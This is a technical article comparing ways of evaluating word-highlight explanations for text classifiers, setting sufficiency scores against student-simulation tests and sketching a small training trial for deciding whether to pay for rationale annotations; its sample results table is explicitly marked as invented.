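The most direct way to score a rationale meant for teaching is to train a model with it and measure how much the model learns. When researchers compared a measure of this kind with sufficiency, the explanation method with the best sufficiency score was one of the least useful for teaching.

### Teachers and students

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat an explanation as a message from a teacher to a student. The teacher is usually a finished classifier, and the student is a second model that learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions, right or wrong. The test has four steps:

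1. The teacher labels a set of texts, and an explanation method marks the words that mattered for each prediction.
2. One student trains on the texts and the teacher's labels.
3. Another student trains on the same texts and labels, and also learns from the marks through attention regularisation or word-level labels.
4. Both students label new texts without any marks.

The score is the difference in how often the two students agree with the teacher:

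simulation accuracy = new texts where student and teacher predict the same class / all new texts

value of the explanations = simulation accuracy with explanations − simulation accuracy without

Withholding the marks in the last step protects the test against label leakage. Pruthi and colleagues tried a trivial code that marked the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the next tenth in negative ones. With 1,000 training texts and attention regularisation, this code lowered a BERT student's agreement with the teacher from 91.5% to 82.8%.

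#### People as teachers

Before testing computer-generated explanations, Pruthi and colleagues checked that student models could learn from human ones. They used the film reviews and rationales that Zaidan and colleagues had collected.

| BERT student | 600 reviews | 900 reviews | 1,200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 75.5% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
| With word-level labels | 75.2% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
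| With attention regularisation | 81.5% | 83.1% | 84.0% |

The "teacher's predictions" here are the true labels, so the value of the explanations is the gain from training with them. With attention regularisation, that gain fell from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the number of reviews doubled. A small pilot could therefore overstate how much rationales would help with a larger collection. The ordinary BERT student was also weak compared with Zaidan and colleagues' much simpler classifier, so it had more room to improve.

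Pruthi and colleagues then damaged the human rationales by randomly unmarking words. The more words they unmarked, the less accurate the student became (a correlation of −0.72). Within this dataset, the student's score tracked a simple kind of rationale quality.

#### Classifiers as teachers

In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT classifier with 93.5% accuracy on IMDb film reviews. Seven explanation methods each marked the top 10% of the words. The marked words differed widely between methods. LIME and attention, for example, shared only 15% of their marked words, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

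The next table shows each method's sufficiency gap alongside the agreement between teacher and student. The two BERT students were trained with attention regularisation on 2,000 reviews. The recurrent student, which has no attention mechanism, was trained on 8,000 reviews with word-level labels.

| Explanation | Sufficiency gap (lower is better) | BERT-base student | BERT-large student | Recurrent student |
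|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.06 | 92.6% | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Attention | 0.11 | 95.2% | 95.4% | 88.3% |
| Layer conductance | 0.11 | 93.5% | 94.1% | 87.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient norm | 0.25 | 92.4% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| Random words | 0.29 | 92.4% | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Trivial code | 0.29 | 88.3% | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 92.2% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
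| DeepLIFT | 0.39 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 86.1% |
| None | | 92.6% | 93.0% | 85.1% |

LIME had by far the best sufficiency, but it did not improve the BERT-base student's agreement with the teacher, and it helped the BERT-large student no more than random words did. DeepLIFT had worse sufficiency than random words, yet it raised both BERT students' agreement by about a point. Attention helped all three students most, including the recurrent one, so its advantage does not seem to come only from attention regularisation.

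Pruthi and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's, which also runs from −1 to 1) of 0.39 between their rankings and those from sufficiency and comprehensiveness combined. Averaging their published figures for each metric separately gives 0.34 for sufficiency and 0.44 for comprehensiveness. The seven correlations for sufficiency range from −0.06 with the BERT-large student in the table to 0.76 with the recurrent one. With nine rankings to compare, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and only the one with the recurrent student does.

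These conditions were favourable for sufficiency. All the scores came from one classifier and one dataset, and every rationale had the same share of words, which avoided most of the problems that distort comparisons between datasets. However, the student test's own rankings also varied with the type of student and the training method. The average correlation between them was 0.52, so the 0.34 for sufficiency is weaker, but not dramatically weaker. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over several kinds of student because of this variation.

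They also tried the test on thirty crowd workers, who studied 40 reviews with explanations and then guessed the teacher's predictions for 20 reviews without them. Workers who had seen random words as explanations were right 75% of the time, against 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the ranking from student models may not carry over to people.

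### Explanations designed to teach

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained the explanations themselves to help a student model learn. Their explainer is a weighted combination of the teacher's attention heads. Training alternates between two updates while the teacher stays fixed. The student first learns to match the teacher's predictions and explanations. Training then adjusts the explainer's weights in the direction that would have made the updated student imitate the teacher better on other texts.

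On IMDb, the teacher was a small ELECTRA model with 48 attention heads. The table shows the median, over five runs, of how often the students' predictions matched the teacher's.

| Explanation | 500 reviews | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.72% | 83.44% | 84.84% |
| Integrated gradients | 82.99% | 81.79% | 84.20% |
| Average of all attention heads | 83.00% | 85.72% | 90.08% |
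| Learned combination of heads | 91.48% | 92.56% | 92.84% |

A student trained on 500 reviews with the learned explanations imitated the teacher better than one trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations. Some of this advantage may come from the extra texts that the explainer learned from, although that information could reach the student only through the weights on the heads. The advantage was much smaller in image classification, where the learned explanations added about 2 points with the smallest training set.

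The learned explanations also agreed better with human rationales. On Movie Reviews they scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the average of all heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The single head that agreed best with people scored 0.75, but finding it required human rationales. In this case, the features that helped a student were fairly close to the ones a person would mark. Fernandes and colleagues still warn against judging explanations by this kind of test alone.

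### Using an explanation and learning from it

Training students is slow, so some researchers have a language model read the explanation and predict the teacher's behaviour instead. Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two approaches in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Separately, they trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, either alone or together with the explanations.

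Some explanations were attributions put into words, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the most influential sentence. Others were rationales the model wrote itself. The table shows changes in the percentage of answers predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Judge, Llama | Student, Llama | Judge, Mistral | Student, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | −1.0 | +9.9 | 0.0 |
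| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +0.5 | +2.8 | +4.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +15.3 | +18.4 | +3.3 |

Giving the judge the most influential sentence helped it a great deal, but training the student on these sentences did not improve its predictions on new questions. A random sentence raised the judge's score for Llama by only 4.5 points, so the attribution had picked out something informative. Step-by-step reasoning helped both the judge and the student, though with Mistral the student gained more from the short explanations written afterwards.

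Sufficiency resembles the judge's test because the classifier receives the rationale as input when it makes its prediction. The training gain resembles the student's test. Hong and Roth studied question answering with explanations written in sentences, so their figures don't transfer to a classifier with highlighted words. But their results show how training on explanations can fail to help even when the explanations contain useful information.

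Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Pairs of phrases had the best sufficiency in 7 of 12 comparisons, and helped a second model imitate the first one most in 9 of 12. This suggests that sufficiency may predict usefulness, but the second model received explanations at test time as well as in training, so its success doesn't show that it had learned anything it could use without them.

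### Imitation and accuracy

When the teacher is a classifier, a student test measures how well the student imitates it, which can improve while the student's accuracy falls. For example, marking the studio's name would help a student imitate the classifier that relied on it, but the student would learn the same shortcut.

Even a large rise in agreement says little about accuracy. With two classes, a student that disagrees with the teacher is right whenever the teacher is wrong, so:

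student accuracy = teacher accuracy − disagreements where the teacher is right + disagreements where the teacher is wrong

Attention-based explanations raised the BERT-base student's agreement with its teacher from 92.6% to 95.2%. With a teacher that is 93.5% accurate, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 86.1% to 99.1% at the first level of agreement, and from 88.7% to 98.3% at the second. Most students will be far from these limits, but the ranges overlap almost completely, so higher agreement does not guarantee higher accuracy.

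The problem disappears with true labels and human rationales, but the student test then measures the training gain directly, so it is no longer a quick way to predict that gain.

### Choosing a measure by purpose

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* concludes that no single metric is enough for every task. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) evaluate explanations for a specific use. They train a model to answer the question that users would face, such as whether a classifier's training data contained a certain error, and give it the explanations users would see. When one explanation helped the model far more than another, it also helped people more. They recommend using the method to narrow down the options before a study with real users.

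The choices in the next table follow the same principle. They are inferences from the experiments above, and no study has tested them together.

| Measure | Checking what a finished model relied on | Comparing explanation methods | Deciding whether to buy annotations | Picking rationales to train on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Useful if compared with random words | Useful within one model, but may favour LIME | Weak evidence | No reliable benefit from filtering | One classifier, two predictions per text |
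| Comprehensiveness | Reveals evidence left in the context | Useful within one model, with similar biases | Largely untested | Largely untested | One further prediction per text |
| Agreement with human rationales | Shows plausibility, not reliance | Shows which method looks most human | Agreement between annotators can reveal unclear instructions | May expose careless annotation | Human rationales for a sample |
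| Sufficiency-accuracy | Shows if the marked words lead to the right label | Risky, because of label leakage | Best cheap hint, but from three datasets | Harmful on two of three datasets as a filter | A pilot set and one or two classifiers |
| Student test | Indirect | Its main use | Becomes a training trial if the labels are true | Can compare groups, not single rationales | Many training runs |
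| Small training trial | Not suitable | Only if the aim is accuracy | Direct answer | Direct answer for groups | A pilot set, test texts and dozens of runs |

The case for using sufficiency is stronger for auditing a finished model than for choosing training material. Kamp and colleagues conclude that it is a poor guide to which information to prioritise in training.

The student test can require training many models, even for a single dataset. Pruthi and colleagues' IMDb results cover ten kinds of explanation (including the controls), seven combinations of student and training method, and two training-set sizes, for a total of 140 trained students. A team deciding only whether to buy rationales needs far fewer runs because it has only a few options to compare.

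### A small training trial

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled snippets of film reviews and can pay for 20 more hours of annotation. At the speeds that Joshi and colleagues measured, 20 hours is enough to mark rationales in 654 snippets whose labels are already known, or to label 510 new ones. The design below is again an inference from the evidence rather than an established procedure. The team trains the same network on four sets of material:

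- **Labels only:** the 1,000 snippets.
- **Rationales:** the 1,000 snippets, with rationales for 654 chosen at random.
- **Shuffled rationales:** the same, but with the marks moved to random places in each snippet, keeping the number and length of the marked phrases.
- **New texts:** the 1,000 snippets and the 510 new ones.

The last set answers the question of cost. Metzner and colleagues included a similar comparison, in which new reports helped more than rationales.

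The shuffled marks show whether it matters which words the annotators chose, which a comparison with labels alone cannot show. Herrewijnen and colleagues often found that random words worked about as well as the annotators' choices. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) found a similar result for written explanations. When the explanation came after the label in the training text, GPT-2 students in three tests scored between 70.3 and 71.0 with intact explanations and between 69.6 and 70.6 with the words in random order.

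Every version needs the same amount of tuning. If the team tries five weights for the attention loss with real rationales, it should also try five with shuffled ones. In both cases, it should choose the weight using texts that aren't in the final test.

#### Two test sets and ten seeds

The team tests each classifier on snippets from the same source and on reviews from another, such as a restaurant review site. Joshi and colleagues found that training on rationales had little effect on familiar data but could help considerably on unfamiliar data. They also found that an hour of marking rationales improved results on unfamiliar data more than an hour of labelling new texts. The team needs the second test set because Ferreira and colleagues found no reliable way to use measurements on familiar texts to pick the models that would do best on other collections.

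Running each version ten times with different random seeds takes 40 runs in total. If macro-F1 has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two versions' averages has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points on the restaurant reviews, the margin there is about 1.9 points. With the variation that Ferreira and colleagues saw on Movie Reviews, ten runs of each version would give a margin of more than 3 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take nearly 100 runs of each.

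More runs can't make up for a small test set. If two classifiers disagree on 6% of the texts, the margin of error for their difference in accuracy is about 1.5 points with 1,000 test texts and about 0.9 with 3,000. Labelling 3,000 snippets by hand would take almost 120 hours, six times the annotation budget, so the trial is practical only if labelled test texts already exist. For reviews, star ratings can often supply the labels.

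#### Reading the results

The following macro-F1 scores are invented, and the example assumes the test sets are large enough that most of the error comes from variation between runs.

| Training material | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.0 | 80.0 |
| Rationales | 88.5 | 83.5 |
| Shuffled rationales | 88.4 | 81.0 |
| New texts | 89.2 | 81.5 |

On film reviews, only the new texts produced a gain larger than the margin of error, and real rationales did about as well as shuffled ones. A team that will classify only film reviews would do better to buy more labels. On restaurant reviews, rationales raised the student's score by 3.5 points, 2.5 of which depended on which words the annotators had marked. This gain was 2.0 points larger than the gain from new texts, just outside the margin of error, so a team that expects unfamiliar reviews has a reason to buy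 rationales.

Before ordering thousands, the team should repeat the comparison with half of the snippets. If the gain is much larger with 500 than with 1,000, following the pattern in Pruthi and colleagues' experiment, it may mostly disappear by the time the collection reaches 10,000.

The team can use the same material to test whether sufficiency predicts the training gain. They score the 654 rationales for sufficiency with classifiers trained on other snippets, then split them into a better-scoring half and a worse-scoring half with the same mix of classes and rationale lengths. Training on each half separately takes another 20 runs. If sufficiency does predict the gain, the better-scoring half should produce the larger one.
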